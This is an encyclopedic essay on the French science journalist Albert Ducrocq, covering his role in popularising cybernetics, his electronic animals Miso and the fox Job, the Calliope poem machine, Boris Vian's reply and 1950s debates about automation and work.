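# Albert Ducrocq: French science journalist, builder of electronic animals and populariser of cybernetics

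## Training, early journalism and the arrival of cybernetics in France

Albert Ducrocq (9 July 1921 – 22 October 2001) was a French science journalist, author and broadcaster. In the early 1950s he was among the first to explain cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to French readers. He came to the subject through physics courses, an enthusiasm for rockets and magazine work. He also built electronic animals, small wheeled machines whose sensors and motors imitated simple animal behaviour. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he became one of France's best-known commentators on space flight, and the public knew him mainly for this work. When he died, the heads of the French space agency called him "a leading figure of the press" in a *Message from CNES President Alain Bensoussan and Director-General Gérard Brachet*.

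### Studies, and whether he was an engineer

Ducrocq, the son of a colonial infantry colonel, went to school in Versailles, at the Collège Saint-Jean-de-Béthune and then the École Sainte-Geneviève. He then studied at the Paris faculties of science and letters and at the École libre des sciences politiques, the forerunner of Sciences Po.

Most of the dates here come from Philippe Jung (2012), in *Hubert Curien et le prix Albert Ducrocq*. Jung belonged to the space club that Ducrocq founded and thought of a memorial prize on the day Ducrocq died, so he writes as an admirer. By his account, Ducrocq entered the École polytechnique, France's most famous engineering school, in May 1940. In November 1944 he took a science degree in Paris in physics, theoretical mechanics and differential calculus. He took political science courses in 1945–46, then prepared a thesis on atomic physics at the Institut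 Poincaré with Louis de Broglie, who won the 1929 Nobel Prize in Physics.

The Polytechnique entry is the only evidence that Ducrocq trained as an engineer, and it is thin. Germany invaded France that same month, Jung names no diploma from the school, and the next item in his chronology is an ordinary university degree four and a half years later. In *La machine à gouverner*, a study of how the French first received computing, Mathieu Triclot (2010) calls another young cybernetics enthusiast, Robert Vallée, a *polytechnicien*, and in the next sentence calls Ducrocq a journalist. This is weak evidence that Ducrocq was not a Polytechnique graduate, because Triclot was not discussing anyone's schooling. Ducrocq had a science degree, but there is no proof that he had an engineering degree. Jung also says that he became an "ingénieur-consultant", which describes an occupation and not a qualification.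 As for the thesis, Jung says that Ducrocq prepared it, but not that he defended it.

In a tribute in the Société astronomique de France's *Centenaire Albert Ducrocq* (2021), a friend calls Ducrocq "un brillant scientifique" and cites as proof a calculation he made about the Soviet probe Luna 9, which landed on the Moon in 1966. His degree and his work with de Broglie give this description some support, but the closest thing to research in Jung's long list of his activities is a report on nuclear energy and rocket propulsion, which he presented to a national aviation congress in April 1947. Christopher Johnson's *‘French’ Cybernetics* (2014) calls him an "electronics specialist" in a footnote, without saying why. That label is better supported, at least as a description of what he did. Jung reports that he taught electronic physics at the École supérieure professionnelle, and he designed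 and built electronic machines for years.

### From rockets to electronics

As a boy Ducrocq built a radio set. In 1937 he visited an exhibition on astronautics at the Palais de la Découverte, the Paris science museum, and he remained interested in the subject. The exhibition's organiser, Alexandre Ananoff, later started an astronautics section for university and school flying clubs, which held monthly lectures at the Sorbonne from November 1945. Ducrocq joined its forty or so members. In April 1946 he offered to write a booklet on nuclear propulsion. On 17 May, aged 24, he lectured at the Sorbonne on "the atomic engine", and the press took notice, according to Jung, because he was so young. Two years later he founded his first association, the Centre d'études atomiques. For these events Jung cites Christian Lardier's *Contribution of Albert Ducrocq (1921–2001) to Astronautics*, which the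 history-of-science bibliography IsisCB lists as a 2010 book chapter. Lardier had joined Ducrocq's club in 1965, so the two main accounts of these years come from within the same circle.

Ducrocq's first books followed the same interests. *L'Humanité devant la navigation interplanétaire*, on interplanetary travel, appeared in 1947. *Les armes secrètes allemandes*, on German secret weapons, came out of a meeting with an American whose job was to study captured German equipment. *Les armes de demain*, on the weapons of the future, followed in 1949. Writing about V-2 rockets and guided bombs already meant writing about automatic control, though Jung does not make this connection.

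Ducrocq began writing for the magazine *Science pour tous* in 1948 and for *Sciences et Avenir* in 1950. His trade was *vulgarisation scientifique*, explaining science to the general public, a term less pejorative in French than "vulgarisation" is in English. Johnson notes that *Sciences et Avenir* was one of the popular magazines that examined cybernetics in its first years in France, so Ducrocq was well placed when the subject arrived.

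Jung dates Ducrocq's passion for cybernetics to 1949, and wrongly describes the field as one of the applications of the transistor. Cybernetics is a theory about how systems regulate themselves, and its standard example, the speed governor of a steam engine, has no electronics. Jung's mistake does suggest that Ducrocq may have started with electronic components and come to the theory from there.

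His first book in the field was *Appareils et Cerveaux électroniques* ("Electronic Devices and Brains", 1952), a 177-page volume in Hachette's Bibliothèque des Merveilles series. Librarians have filed it under cybernetics, electronics and servomechanisms. It appeared a year before *La pensée artificielle* by the science writer Pierre de Latil, which Triclot calls the first French book devoted to cybernetics. *Les machines à penser* by Louis Couffignal, who designed France's first large calculating machines, also came out in 1952, and a volume of lectures with *La cybernétique* in its title had appeared in 1951. Triclot's description is correct only if "devoted to" means a general introduction by one author.

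In 1957 Ducrocq became president of the Fédération nationale d'automatismes, a national automation federation. Jung attributes his election to the robots he had built and the books he had written about them, and says the presidency earned him an invitation to the ITM-VT in Moscow, the institute that built early Soviet computers. Jung is the only source for the invitation and the reason for it. Jung gives no date, but if the invitation followed from the presidency, it came in 1957 at the earliest. A visit around then would fit with Ducrocq's known travel to the Soviet Union at the end of the decade.

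### Cybernetics, feedback and asservissement

A room thermostat illustrates most of what a newcomer needs to know about cybernetics. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees. If the thermometer reads 18, the two-degree gap closes a switch that starts the boiler. When the room reaches 20, the switch opens and the boiler stops. If somebody then opens a window, the temperature drops and the cycle starts again. The thermostat needs no separate sensors for open windows, cold nights or badly fitted doors, because each disturbance produces a gap between the target and the reading.

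In feedback, information about a system's result goes back to its input and corrects its course. A thermostat, for example, returns a temperature reading to the heater's switch. A heater on a timer has no such feedback, so it runs from six until eight whatever the weather.

The thermostat also uses a tiny signal to control the boiler's large output, and this disproportion struck de Broglie. In *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la cybernétique* (1951) he suggested defining the whole field as the science of *déclenchements*, or triggerings, meaning actions that use negligible energy to set off or alter something vastly bigger. His example was the ball governor on a steam turbine. When the turbine runs too fast, the spinning balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, so the speed falls back to normal. De Broglie pointed out that engineers had understood such governors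 long before anyone spoke of cybernetics. He thought the new science had invented less than people supposed, but had revealed the link between fields that had grown up separately, such as governors, telephone transmission, calculating machines and the nervous system.

French writers had some trouble translating the English word "control", which covers both directing a thing and keeping it on course, because the French *contrôle* usually means checking it afterwards. Johnson shows how early French authors translated it with several words: *commande* for the order itself, *régulation* for holding a system steady, and *asservissement*, literally "enslavement", for making one mechanism follow another's commands. The mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud explained *asservissement* through the Latin *servus*, slave. One part of the machine gives the orders and another does the tiring work. By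 that definition, the heater on a timer is an example, because the timer controls the heater.

In *Découverte de la cybernétique*, his 1955 introduction to the subject, Ducrocq explained cybernetic control with the example of a ship. The captain chooses the destination, the pilot works out the course and the helmsman steers. If orders only travelled down this chain, the ship would drift and miss its port. So the pilot has to compare the actual course with the intended one, measure the deviation (*écart*) and send the helmsman corrections. Ducrocq counted only this circular kind of command as "asservissement au sens cybernétique du terme", a definition that includes the thermostat but not the timer. The distinction also shaped his view of factories, where a worker who watches a machine tool and corrects its errors provides the feedback by eye. A machine that could sense its own errors would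 take over that job.

### How the subject reached France

The mathematician Norbert Wiener developed these ideas during the Second World War while working on anti-aircraft fire. Aircraft had doubled their speed and altitude between the wars, and gunners needed an automatic link between radar and gun. Jérôme Segal's *Du comportement des avions ennemis aux modélisations de la connaissance* (2004) describes how Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict where a plane would be when the shell arrived. Studying the flight paths of pursued aircraft, they noticed that a pilot behaves like a servomechanism, a device that uses its own errors to correct its course. Their predictor lost out to a rival from Bell Laboratories, but with the Mexican cardiologist Arturo Rosenblueth they extended the comparison between man and machine to nervous disorders in which patients lose coordination of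 their movements.

Wiener's *Cybernetics* came to be written, and published in Paris, partly by luck. In the spring of 1947 Wiener came to France for a mathematics congress at Nancy. In Paris he met Enrique Freymann of the publishing house Hermann, who persuaded him to write a general account, which he had always refused to do. Wiener wrote it that summer in Mexico. According to Triclot, the press of Wiener's own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected and tried to recover the rights. The two houses agreed to publish the book jointly, with Hermann keeping the international market. It appeared on 22 October 1948 and went through five printings in six months, though it mixed difficult mathematics with philosophy and neither Wiener nor Freymann had expected it to sell.

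It was also in English. Johnson observes that no French translation appeared until 2014, although Wiener's more accessible second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, came out in French in 1952. French readers without English or mathematics had to learn about cybernetics from someone else, which gave Latil, Guilbaud and Ducrocq a considerable opportunity.

On 28 December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar interested in logic, published an article on cybernetics in *Le Monde*, under a heading that referred to a "machine à gouverner" (a machine for governing). He listed five kinds of device: reading machines for the blind, document sorters, anti-aircraft predictors, machines to run banks or postal cheque services, and chess players. He argued that they all gathered and processed information to reach decisions. He then imagined a state that held all the data and all the calculating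 power. Without using force, it could leave every other player to choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan. Triclot considers the article remarkably far-sighted for a time when there were hardly any computers in the world and none in France. He also thinks it missed the decisive idea of the universal machine, which can do all five jobs by running different stored programs.

Dubarle soon became less alarmed. The Catholic-leaning review *Esprit* devoted part of its September 1950 issue to cybernetics. Its editor, Albert Béguin, took up the alarm in "L'âge des robots", while Dubarle wrote in the same issue that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist. The communist press attacked cybernetics as an American mystification.

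Meanwhile, enthusiasts had formed the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, the first learned society devoted to the subject, on the initiative of Robert Vallée and with Wiener and de Broglie as patrons. Its members included Dubarle, Couffignal, Guilbaud, Latil and Ducrocq. Triclot and the Société informatique de France (2019) date its founding to 1950, but Johnson gives 1949, as does the title of Ronan Le Roux's chapter on the society, *Le Cercle d’études cybernétiques (1949-1953)* (2018). The earlier date is the better one, since Le Roux was writing the society's own history. The later one probably reflects its first public activity, a series of lectures under de Broglie's patronage in the spring of 1950. The Cercle held fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. Johnson and Triclot both confirm Ducrocq's membership, though Jung's admiring biography oddly never mentions it. If Ducrocq really had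 prepared a thesis with de Broglie, he already knew one of the society's patrons.

De Broglie, a cautious patron, admired what the new calculating machines could do and expected physiologists to learn something about the brain from them. He did not believe that the machines thought, because they lacked consciousness and any urge to go beyond what was already known. Ducrocq soon began building machines to show how much of judgement and memory an engineer could reproduce.

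Ducrocq had a model for his electronic animals in the electric tortoises of the British neurophysiologist Grey Walter, which sought out light and backed away from obstacles. From 8 to 13 January 1951 the CNRS, France's national research centre, held an international colloquium in Paris on calculating machines and human thought (*Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine*, 1951). Couffignal organised the meeting, and Walter and Wiener both attended. De Broglie chaired the section on large calculators, where the American Howard Aiken reported on his Mark II, III and IV machines. Ducrocq's first electronic animal, Miso, followed in 1952.

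## The electronic animals and the poem machine

Grey Walter's tortoises were three-wheeled machines, each with a photocell and two motors. One motor drove the front wheel and the other, the exploration motor, steered it. A tortoise headed for a faint light, and when its shell hit something, the exploration motor turned it away, always in the same direction. To Ducrocq this was only a set of reflexes, because each sensor signal directly triggered one fixed action. He wanted an electronic animal whose response would also depend on its past.

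In 1928, before Walter built his tortoises, the electronics company Philips presented Philidog, an electric dog with photocells for eyes. The blog post *philidog, miso and more vehicles* reproduces an account of it from the October 1957 issue of the magazine *Atomes*. A lamp aimed at one eye started one motor, and a lamp aimed at both brought the dog straight forward. When the dog was half a metre from the lamp, relays cut the motors and a horn sounded as a bark. Philips gave hundreds of demonstrations before the dog disappeared during the German occupation.

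Ducrocq explained his circuits in an article about his animals. An online transcription preserves the text but gives no title, date or magazine name, so the original publication remains unidentified. In *Afterthought to "A Robo-Poet Does Not Scare Us"*, Walach credits a passage from it to Pierre de Latil's *Thinking by Machine*. That attribution is unlikely, because the writer says "we" when describing how Miso was built, and the transcription ends with Ducrocq's name. The article mentions transistors the size of a gramophone needle as a future development, which suggests it was written in the early or middle 1950s.

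### Miso

Ducrocq built Miso at Versailles from Meccano, the metal construction toy. Latil dates the machine to 1952. The blog post dates a photograph of it in Ducrocq's *L'Ère des robots* (1953) to 1950, but the book's caption has no date, so Latil's date is better supported.

Miso detected objects with twelve metal plates around its body rather than a photocell. Each plate acted on an electronic oscillator. When a hand, or any object other than a perfect insulator, came near a plate, the current in the oscillator changed and tripped a relay. Ducrocq compared this to a mine detector. The name comes from the Greek for hatred, since the machine turned away from whatever it detected, including its maker's hand. Latil said that a small change would turn it into a "Philo", which would approach things instead.

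Miso had three wheels at the corners of a triangle and a fourth, the driving wheel, in the centre. Chains kept all four parallel, so Miso could turn on the spot and set off in any direction. As it moved, only the five or six plates at the front were active. If they detected an obstacle, Miso stopped immediately and pivoted until the way was clear. Ducrocq later added touch contacts to detect insulating objects that the plates missed, and a feeler on the central wheel to detect steep slopes.

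The addition that interested Ducrocq most was what he called a decision organ. He fitted a reversing switch so that Miso, unlike the tortoises, could turn either right or left at an obstacle. A metal disc controlled the switch. Each right turn moved the disc one way and each left turn moved it back, so its position recorded how far Miso had turned overall. Miso always made its next turn in the direction that reduced this total. After 50 degrees to the right and 30 to the left, for example, it turned left. Ducrocq wrote that the animal did not "like" turning and that a right turn left it with a bad memory.

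He then made every turn cost an extra 10 degrees on the disc, however small the turn was. He called this a *prise en charge*, the French term for the fixed charge at the start of a taxi ride. Suppose Miso has made three right turns, of 15, 20 and 15 degrees, and one left turn of 60:

| | Angle turned | Fixed charge | Total on the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 80 |
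| Left | 60 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 70 |

The right-hand total is larger, so Miso turns left next. Without the charge, the totals would be 50 and 60, and Miso would turn right. The charge therefore makes several small turns count for more than one large one.

The disc stored only the 10-degree difference between the 80 and the 70. One right turn of 30 degrees followed by one left turn of 20 would leave it in the same position (40 minus 30), and Miso would then behave the same way after either history.

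Three more machines came between Miso and the fox. Ducrocq named them Barbara, Cesare and Felapton, after the Latin words medieval students used to remember the valid forms of syllogism. Barbara stands for three universal statements: all men are mortal, all Greeks are men, so all Greeks are mortal. The names suggest he already had reasoning in mind, but the machines are poorly documented. Photographs show tricycles much like Walter's, but with two photocells instead of one.

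### Job, the electronic fox

Job, the fifth of the series, survives in the collections of the Musée des arts et métiers in Paris. It weighed 4 kilograms and ran on three wheels, with a head that swept through 180 degrees. A two-way switch sent the battery current either to the driving motor, which made the fox walk, or to the exploration motor, which made it search.

Ducrocq gave it five senses:

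- Sight came from two photocells with blinkers.
- Hearing came from a simple carbon microphone and an amplifier.
- A sense of direction came from a potentiometer, or variable resistor, in the neck, which registered where the head was pointing.
- Touch came from contacts in the head that closed when something pressed against them.
- *Flair*, or scent, came from a metal plate on the muzzle. It worked like Miso's plates and smelled nothing.

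The blinkers made each photocell directional, which Ducrocq thought gave the fox some perception of depth. A single cell cannot distinguish a lamp from another that is four times as strong and twice as far away. (His text has "half as far", which must be a slip, because a stronger lamp at a shorter distance would simply look brighter.)

Touch had priority over the other senses. A fox that walks into a chair has to stop, whatever it sees or hears, so Ducrocq wired the touch contacts directly to the two-way switch. He considered this the fox's reflex. The muzzle plate could also work the switch, through its own relay. Sight, hearing and direction acted indirectly, by controlling two vacuum tubes. The tubes' combined current ran through a single relay and determined whether the fox walked or searched.

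This relay opened when the current fell below 0.50 milliamp, but closed again only when it reached 1 milliamp. Ducrocq gave the example of a fox that sees a light while the relay is closed. The current is 0.51 milliamp, so the relay stays closed and the fox has "decided" to walk. A faint sound then pushes the current below 0.50, the relay opens, and the fox stops to search. When the sound ends, the current returns to 0.51, but this is too low to close the relay, so the fox keeps searching. The same current therefore produces walking before the sound and searching after it. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it so that the boiler does not switch on and off every few seconds.

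The fox's longer memory was a motor that Ducrocq called the *caractériel*, from the French for character. It ran together with the exploration motor and slowly turned a second potentiometer, which changed the sensitivity of one of the two tubes. So whenever the senses set the fox searching, they could also change how it would respond next time. Ducrocq did not want the character to change constantly, so he added a control that could bypass the motor, depending on how long the motor had run, how far the fox had moved and the state of the muzzle relay. With the motor bypassed, the fox had only "moods", caused by changes in battery voltage.

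Ducrocq called this integrative memory and contrasted it with recording. A gramophone disc stores sounds in order and plays them back. In integrative memory, he wrote, each event leaves a small dent in an initially flat surface, which keeps its overall shape after the details of every event have gone. He believed that a person's mentality forms this way. The *caractériel* and Miso's disc both fit this description, but each reduces the whole past to the position of one moving part. Human memory may well blend events together, but people can also recall a particular day, which Ducrocq's machines could not do.

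The influence of the past also varied with the position of the fox's head. The tube that carried the memory was most sensitive when the head faced forwards and least sensitive when it was fully turned. Ducrocq described this in human terms too, saying that the fox lived mainly on its memory when looking straight ahead and relied on its perceptions when looking sideways.

Ducrocq also interrupted the fox's senses. He believed that the human brain works in isolation except for brief moments, ten or twelve times a second, when it takes in information. As evidence he cited the cinema, where separate pictures merge into movement above about a dozen a second. In the fox, one contact closed after every three turns of a rear wheel and another after every six. When both were closed, the head swept round, the *caractériel* ran and all perception stopped. Perception resumed when the head met an obstacle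 or reached the end of its swing, where the past counted least, so the fox met the world, in his words, with a new mind. The parallel with the brain is loose, because the fox's interruptions depended on distance travelled rather than time and would not have occurred while it stood still.

### Whether the fox modelled judgement

Ducrocq claimed that combining three senses in this way reproduced judgement. He argued that an act of the brain, unlike a reflex, involves a decision based on both present impressions and stored memories. The fox meets this definition because its behaviour depended on the light and sound around it and on the position of a potentiometer that earlier events had moved.

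But the definition is very easy to meet. A thermostat whose dial slips a little each time the boiler runs also combines the present temperature with its own past, and few people would say that it judges. The fox's circuit added up several signals and compared the total with a threshold, while experience changed the strength of one of those signals.

The circuit did not register whether an action had turned out well. The fox could not learn to stop at a whistle that came before every collision, because no part of it linked one event to another. It also could not learn a route or come to prefer turns that had succeeded. Walach writes that Ducrocq designed his creatures to learn, but experience changed the fox's behaviour without improving it, so the claim is true only if any lasting change counts as learning.

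Ducrocq was more modest about the fox than his vocabulary suggests. He called it an elementary scale model ("modèle réduit"), and compared its two photocells with the 140 million cells of the human retina and its few tubes with some 10 billion neurons. He expected later machines to make his tinkering look disconcertingly poor. He thought that such animals could help scientists study the nervous system, and that they would be followed by a population of working robots. But he described no experiment that compared the fox's behaviour with a real animal's, so the resemblance rests on his analogies. Some of the public took the machines more seriously. Walach quotes an American newspaper of October 1953 that called them "suggestive of witchcraft".

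### Calliope and its claim to be first

Ducrocq's other well-known machine, Calliope, used chance to produce poems and pictures. He named it after the Greek muse of epic poetry. Diccan's *Digital Art History*, part of a website on digital art, gives the fullest account of the pictures, in which Calliope issued random binary commands and Ducrocq followed them as he painted the image by hand.

How Calliope chose words is less clear. *L'Ère des robots* ends with a proposal to give every notion a binary number, followed by a discussion of artificial art. If Calliope used such a code, it could have chosen words by the equivalent of tossing a coin. Four tosses have sixteen possible outcomes, enough to pick one word from a list of sixteen, and ten tosses can pick from a list of 1,024. A fixed order of subject, verb and object would then turn the chosen words into a sentence. For a picture, each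 toss could make one square of a grid black or white. This is a reconstruction from the book's contents, not a description of Ducrocq's wiring.

Walach searched for Calliope's poems and found none online, so their quality is hard to judge. According to Walach, Ducrocq described the output as an imitation of surrealism. This was a shrewd choice because the surrealists had tried to write without conscious control, and readers of such verse do not expect it to make ordinary sense.

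The machine's date is uncertain as well. Walach gives 1952 and Diccan's *Arts of the text* gives 1953, while a caption elsewhere on the same website places it in the 1960s. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because Calliope was almost certainly the "robot poet" that the novelist Boris Vian had read about in a newspaper by April 1953. Huglo uses the same phrase for Calliope in *Essai sur la poésie numérique de Jacques Donguy*, a review of a history of digital poetry.

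Diccan calls Calliope the first automatic poem generator and, in *L'art Génératif*, the first machine to generate text automatically. Both claims are false, because the Somerset printer and inventor John Clark exhibited the Eureka, a clockwork machine for composing Latin verse, at the Egyptian Hall in London in 1845. Sharples (2023), in *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine*, explains how it worked. Six drums carried rows of wires. Each row spelled one word, and the length of each wire stood for a letter. A mechanism spun the drums separately and stopped them at unpredictable positions. Wooden staves marked with the alphabet then dropped onto the wires, and the line appeared letter by letter in small windows. One line it produced was "Impia verba domi conjungunt crimina mala", roughly "wicked words at home connect evil crimes".

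Every line had the same pattern of adjective, noun, adverb, verb, noun and adjective, and Clark had chosen words that fitted the metre in any combination. The drums could produce 15 × 16 × 16 × 18 × 19 × 20 different lines, or 26,265,600. A critic complained in 1845 that a schoolboy could do the same with six piles of paper slips. He was right in principle, and the objection would apply to any machine that fills a fixed pattern with random words. But the Eureka mechanised the process more than a century before Calliope.

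Calliope may not have been the first electronic text generator, because Christopher Strachey programmed the Manchester University computer to write love letters in 1952. Strachey's program came first if Calliope dates from 1953, but the order is unknown if Calliope dates from 1952. His program filled the gaps in set sentences with words from lists of adjectives, nouns, adverbs and verbs. Carpenter (2024), in *Text Generation and Other Uneasy Human-Machine Collaborations*, prints a letter that begins "Honey moppet, my fondest fervour longs for your passion".

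Ducrocq's strongest remaining claim is to have built the first electronic machine for writing poems, because not everyone counts Strachey's letters as poetry. Carpenter reports that the historian Christopher Funkhouser left them out of a history of digital poetry for that reason and began with Theo Lutz's computer texts of 1959. Calliope is several years older than those texts. Diccan also suggests, more cautiously, that Ducrocq painted the first pixelated image. That depends on what counts as a pixel, since nineteenth-century punched-card looms had already woven pictures from separate points. Letting chance choose the points would be more original.

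### Boris Vian's reply

Vian, an engineer by training as well as a novelist and jazz trumpeter, responded to the news with the essay "Un robot-poète ne nous fait pas peur" ("A robot poet does not scare us"). The auction house Aguttes, which catalogued the manuscript, dates the essay's publication in the weekly *Arts* to 10 April 1953. The essay names Ducrocq but not Calliope, and Vian cheerfully admits he has no idea how the machine works.

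Vian supposes that the robot picks words from a stock and puts them in grammatical order. In *A Robo-Poet Does Not Scare Us*, translated into English by Branch (2013), he says that the most minor writer does this all day long, so there is nothing to marvel at. But he concedes that if poetry is vague, bizarre and dreamlike, the robot will always win, because it chooses words without a past to influence it. A human poet who comes up with a startling phrase, he says, has probably just read too much Mallarmé. He concludes that writers should give everything they write an extremely precise meaning. This is a good answer to Calliope in particular, because the machine selects words by chance and not to express a meaning.

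Vian also reminds his readers that how a robot works depends on what people put into it. If the machine is a poet, Ducrocq is a maker of poets, which Vian thinks is better. His main advice is to stay versatile. One robot may write poems, another cook and a third do mathematics, but people can do all three, as well as swim and make love. He urges them to refuse to become specialised workers and to learn enough cybernetics to explain the robot to its face. He suggests insulting it with "Get lost, FATTY robot!", because a robot that could do everything would weigh tens of tons.

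Branch reads the essay as a disguised attack on Jean-Paul Sartre, whom Vian often mocked. One joke about preceding essence supports this reading, since it plays on Sartre's slogan "existence precedes essence". The rest makes good sense as a piece about machines. Branch identifies Vian's "electric tortoises" in the notes as a popular wind-up toy, but Vian must mean Grey Walter's tortoises, because he mentions them alongside a machine by the British cybernetician Ross Ashby.

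Vian's argument about the robot's weight is the weakest part of his case. He assumed that every new skill needs its own machinery. This was true of Ducrocq's inventions, since the fox could find a lamp and Calliope could write verse, but neither could do the other's task. Like Dubarle in 1948, Vian overlooked the universal machine, which can take on a new job without getting heavier. The Manchester machine that wrote Strachey's love letters was already doing calculations in optics and aerodynamics.

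## What Ducrocq expected of machines, and who disagreed

Vian thought people could stay ahead of robots by refusing to specialise. Ducrocq wanted people to hand over whole jobs to machines, and in *Découverte de la cybernétique* (1955) he explained which jobs they would take over and why this would be good. He based his argument on the example of a ship, which he also used to define cybernetic control.

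### The diagram of the ship

Ducrocq's block diagram of the ship, which Johnson reproduces, shows a captain, a pilot and a helmsman. The pilot plans the course and detects deviations from it.

People and machines can fill these posts in any combination. In a single human body, Ducrocq wrote, one person wears the costumes of captain, pilot and helmsman in turn, or all three at once, and this is why our movements are so flexible. In a factory, different people and machines share the posts. A lathe that turns metal rods to a thickness of 20 millimetres is a simple example:

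| Post | Ship | Ordinary lathe | Self-correcting lathe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain: sets the goal | Chooses the port | Engineer specifies 20 mm | Engineer specifies 20 mm |
| Pilot: plans the actions | Plots the course | Gears fix the sequence of cuts | Control unit stores the sequence |
| Pilot: detects deviations | Compares actual and intended course | Worker sees that a rod is too thick | Gauge measures the rod |
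| Helmsman: acts | Moves the rudder | Worker adjusts the cutting tool | Motor adjusts the cutting tool |

### From the flint to the self-correcting factory

Ducrocq presented the history of technology as a long transfer of these posts from the body to the machine. Early humans picked up sharp flints, then learned to copy and improve them. He defined a tool as a means of selectively applying energy supplied by the user's muscles. A machine converts energy into a form suited to a particular action. Until the end of the eighteenth century, this energy came from people or nature. Steam engines and electric motors then freed machines from both, and machine tools multiplied.

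Engineers also linked a machine's movements together, so that one command started a fixed sequence. But mechanical parts always have a little play (*jeu*), which adds up along the chain. If each of ten linkages is loose by a tenth of a millimetre, the last part can be a millimetre out of place. Where the work needed more precision, factories broke the chain and put a person at the break to watch the work and correct the machine.

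Ducrocq objected that the factory no longer needed the worker's strength but still used the worker as a mere link (*maillon*) in a control loop, which he called a way of bullying people ("brimer l'homme"). He conceded that this had seemed necessary when nobody could see another way to do the work. Electronics now offered one, since electrical signals could replace the chain of moving parts and make the comparison that the worker made by eye. He wrote that people had already stopped serving as motors, and that in the second half of the century they would stop serving as helmsmen, which would be their true liberation. He called the new kind of factory the *usine asservie*, the factory under feedback control.

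In Ducrocq's own diagram the pilot detects deviations, so "helmsman" is the wrong post. A motor can replace a helmsman, but replacing a pilot takes a machine that can measure, compare and choose a correction. Ducrocq expected such machines, and wrote that they would move back up the circuit and take over "tous les postes du schéma cybernétique" (every post in the cybernetic diagram).

Ducrocq used aviation to show how quickly this was happening. In 1930 a pilot handled an aircraft much as a rider handles a horse. Twenty-five years later, radar and other electronic equipment came between the pilot and the aircraft, and an automatic pilot could hold the course. Holding an aircraft's course was harder than steering a ship, because an aircraft moves in three dimensions and a deviation on one axis causes a deviation on another. Airliners still carried pilots, who now spent more of their time watching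 instruments. The example therefore supports Ducrocq's prediction about machines better than his prediction about liberation.

"Every post" should include the captain's, which would mean that machines chose the goals. But in the article about his electronic animals, Ducrocq predicted that the earth would inevitably fill with robots of the most diverse "races", "un peuple d'esclaves" (a people of slaves) able to do any material task that humans chose to give them. The image fits the engineering word *asservissement*, which comes from the Latin for slave, but if the robots take orders, a human is still the captain. The two statements agree only if "every post" meant every post below the captain's.

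### Computers

Ducrocq gave computers a chapter of *Découverte* and a twenty-page directory of the world's machines, but he did not consider a calculating machine with a fixed programme truly cybernetic. Latil agreed, because such a machine is automatic but rigid. A computer that prints a tide table, for example, is like a heater on a timer, because it completes its sequence whatever the sea does. If engineers connect it to a water gauge and a lock gate, it can be part of a feedback loop.

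The distinction is sound, but rigidity is a poor reason for it. A thermostat's rule is as fixed as a computer's programme, but it qualifies because it receives information about its results. By 1955 a computer's next step could also depend on an earlier result, so "rigid" no longer described computers well.

Ducrocq predicted from the growth in Western countries that the number of computers in the world would double every two years. In 2008, 53 years after the book, the research firm Gartner estimated that more than a billion personal computers were in use worldwide. Doubling every two years for 53 years is about a 95-million-fold increase, so a billion computers in 2008 would mean only ten or eleven in 1955, and his own directory suggests that there were many more. If the true figure was about 250, the number doubled every 2.4 years on average.

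He was therefore a little too optimistic over half a century, at least about what people would call computers. Adding the processors in telephones, cars and washing machines would bring the total closer to his curve. His forecast was still very good for a trend drawn from a few years of data, and he may not have meant it to run for so long.

### Whether machines judge and remember

Ducrocq said that his fox's circuits reproduced judgement and a kind of memory. Latil, the science correspondent of *Le Figaro*, thought it a mistake to credit machines with such faculties. According to *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, Latil's *La pensée artificielle* was an enormous success and won Wiener's personal approval.

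Latil used the title "Artificial Thought" to mean that a machine records thinking people have already done, not that machines think. For instance, someone works out that a boiler should stop when the room reaches 20 degrees and builds that conclusion into a switch, which can then act on it without reasoning. Latil avoided the word *erreur* for a machine's deviation from its course because he held that machines do not make errors.

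Latil also thought that people could learn something about themselves from machines. If a device with no attention or judgement can do work that seemed to need them, perhaps philosophers have divided up the mind in the wrong way. Ducrocq would have welcomed part of this, since he wanted his animals to help scientists study the nervous system. But when he found a circuit that met a simple definition of judgement, he applied the word to it, whereas Latil would have examined what the word meant.

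Latil's approach is better here, because the fox added up signals rather than weighing reasons. But Latil did not always follow it. He wrote that Miso "abhors" the objects it approaches.

Guilbaud was more dismissive. In *La Cybernétique* (1954) he made fun of writers who confused *servo-mécanismes* with *cerveaux mécaniques*, mechanical brains. A similar complaint could be made about Ducrocq, who had put "electronic brains" in the title of his 1952 book. Diner, in *Art et cybernétique*, reprints a passage in which Guilbaud complains that organisers of fairs and exhibitions feel obliged to offer some "cybernetic" attraction. He adds that nobody has to reduce the field to a superior Concours Lépine, the French competition for amateur inventors, and sets aside the "ménagerie électronique" and the "mythology of machines".

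The passage names nobody, but French readers in 1954 would probably have thought of Walter's tortoises and Ducrocq's foxes. Guilbaud, a mathematician, gave more than half of his short book to codes, signals and the theory of information. The animals contributed nothing to these subjects. They were more useful for teaching, because someone who watched Miso stop short of a hand and turn away could see how a sensor controls a motor without reading any mathematics.

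### Whether automation frees people

Wiener shared Ducrocq's dislike of repetitive factory work. In 1950 he wrote that giving people purely repetitive factory tasks degrades them almost as much as chaining them to an oar and using them as a source of power. This is very close to Ducrocq's contrast between people as motors and people as helmsmen. Wiener's book had appeared in French three years before *Découverte*, so Ducrocq may have taken the idea from him.

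Ducrocq and Wiener disagreed about what automation would do to workers. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener also compared automatic machines to slaves, but he concluded that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. If a machine can inspect bolts for one franc an hour, a human inspector who works at the same speed cannot charge much more and keep the job. By this reasoning, the "people of slaves" that was supposed to free workers would lower their wages.

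In Johnson's account, Ducrocq's argument is about the quality of the work and leaves out the wage. Losing a degrading job liberates only someone who has a better job to go to or another source of income. Wiener had found a real gap in the optimists' case. But he also expected automation to cause far worse unemployment than that of the 1930s, and that did not happen in the following decades. In France, unemployment stayed low until the mid-1970s while factories automated.

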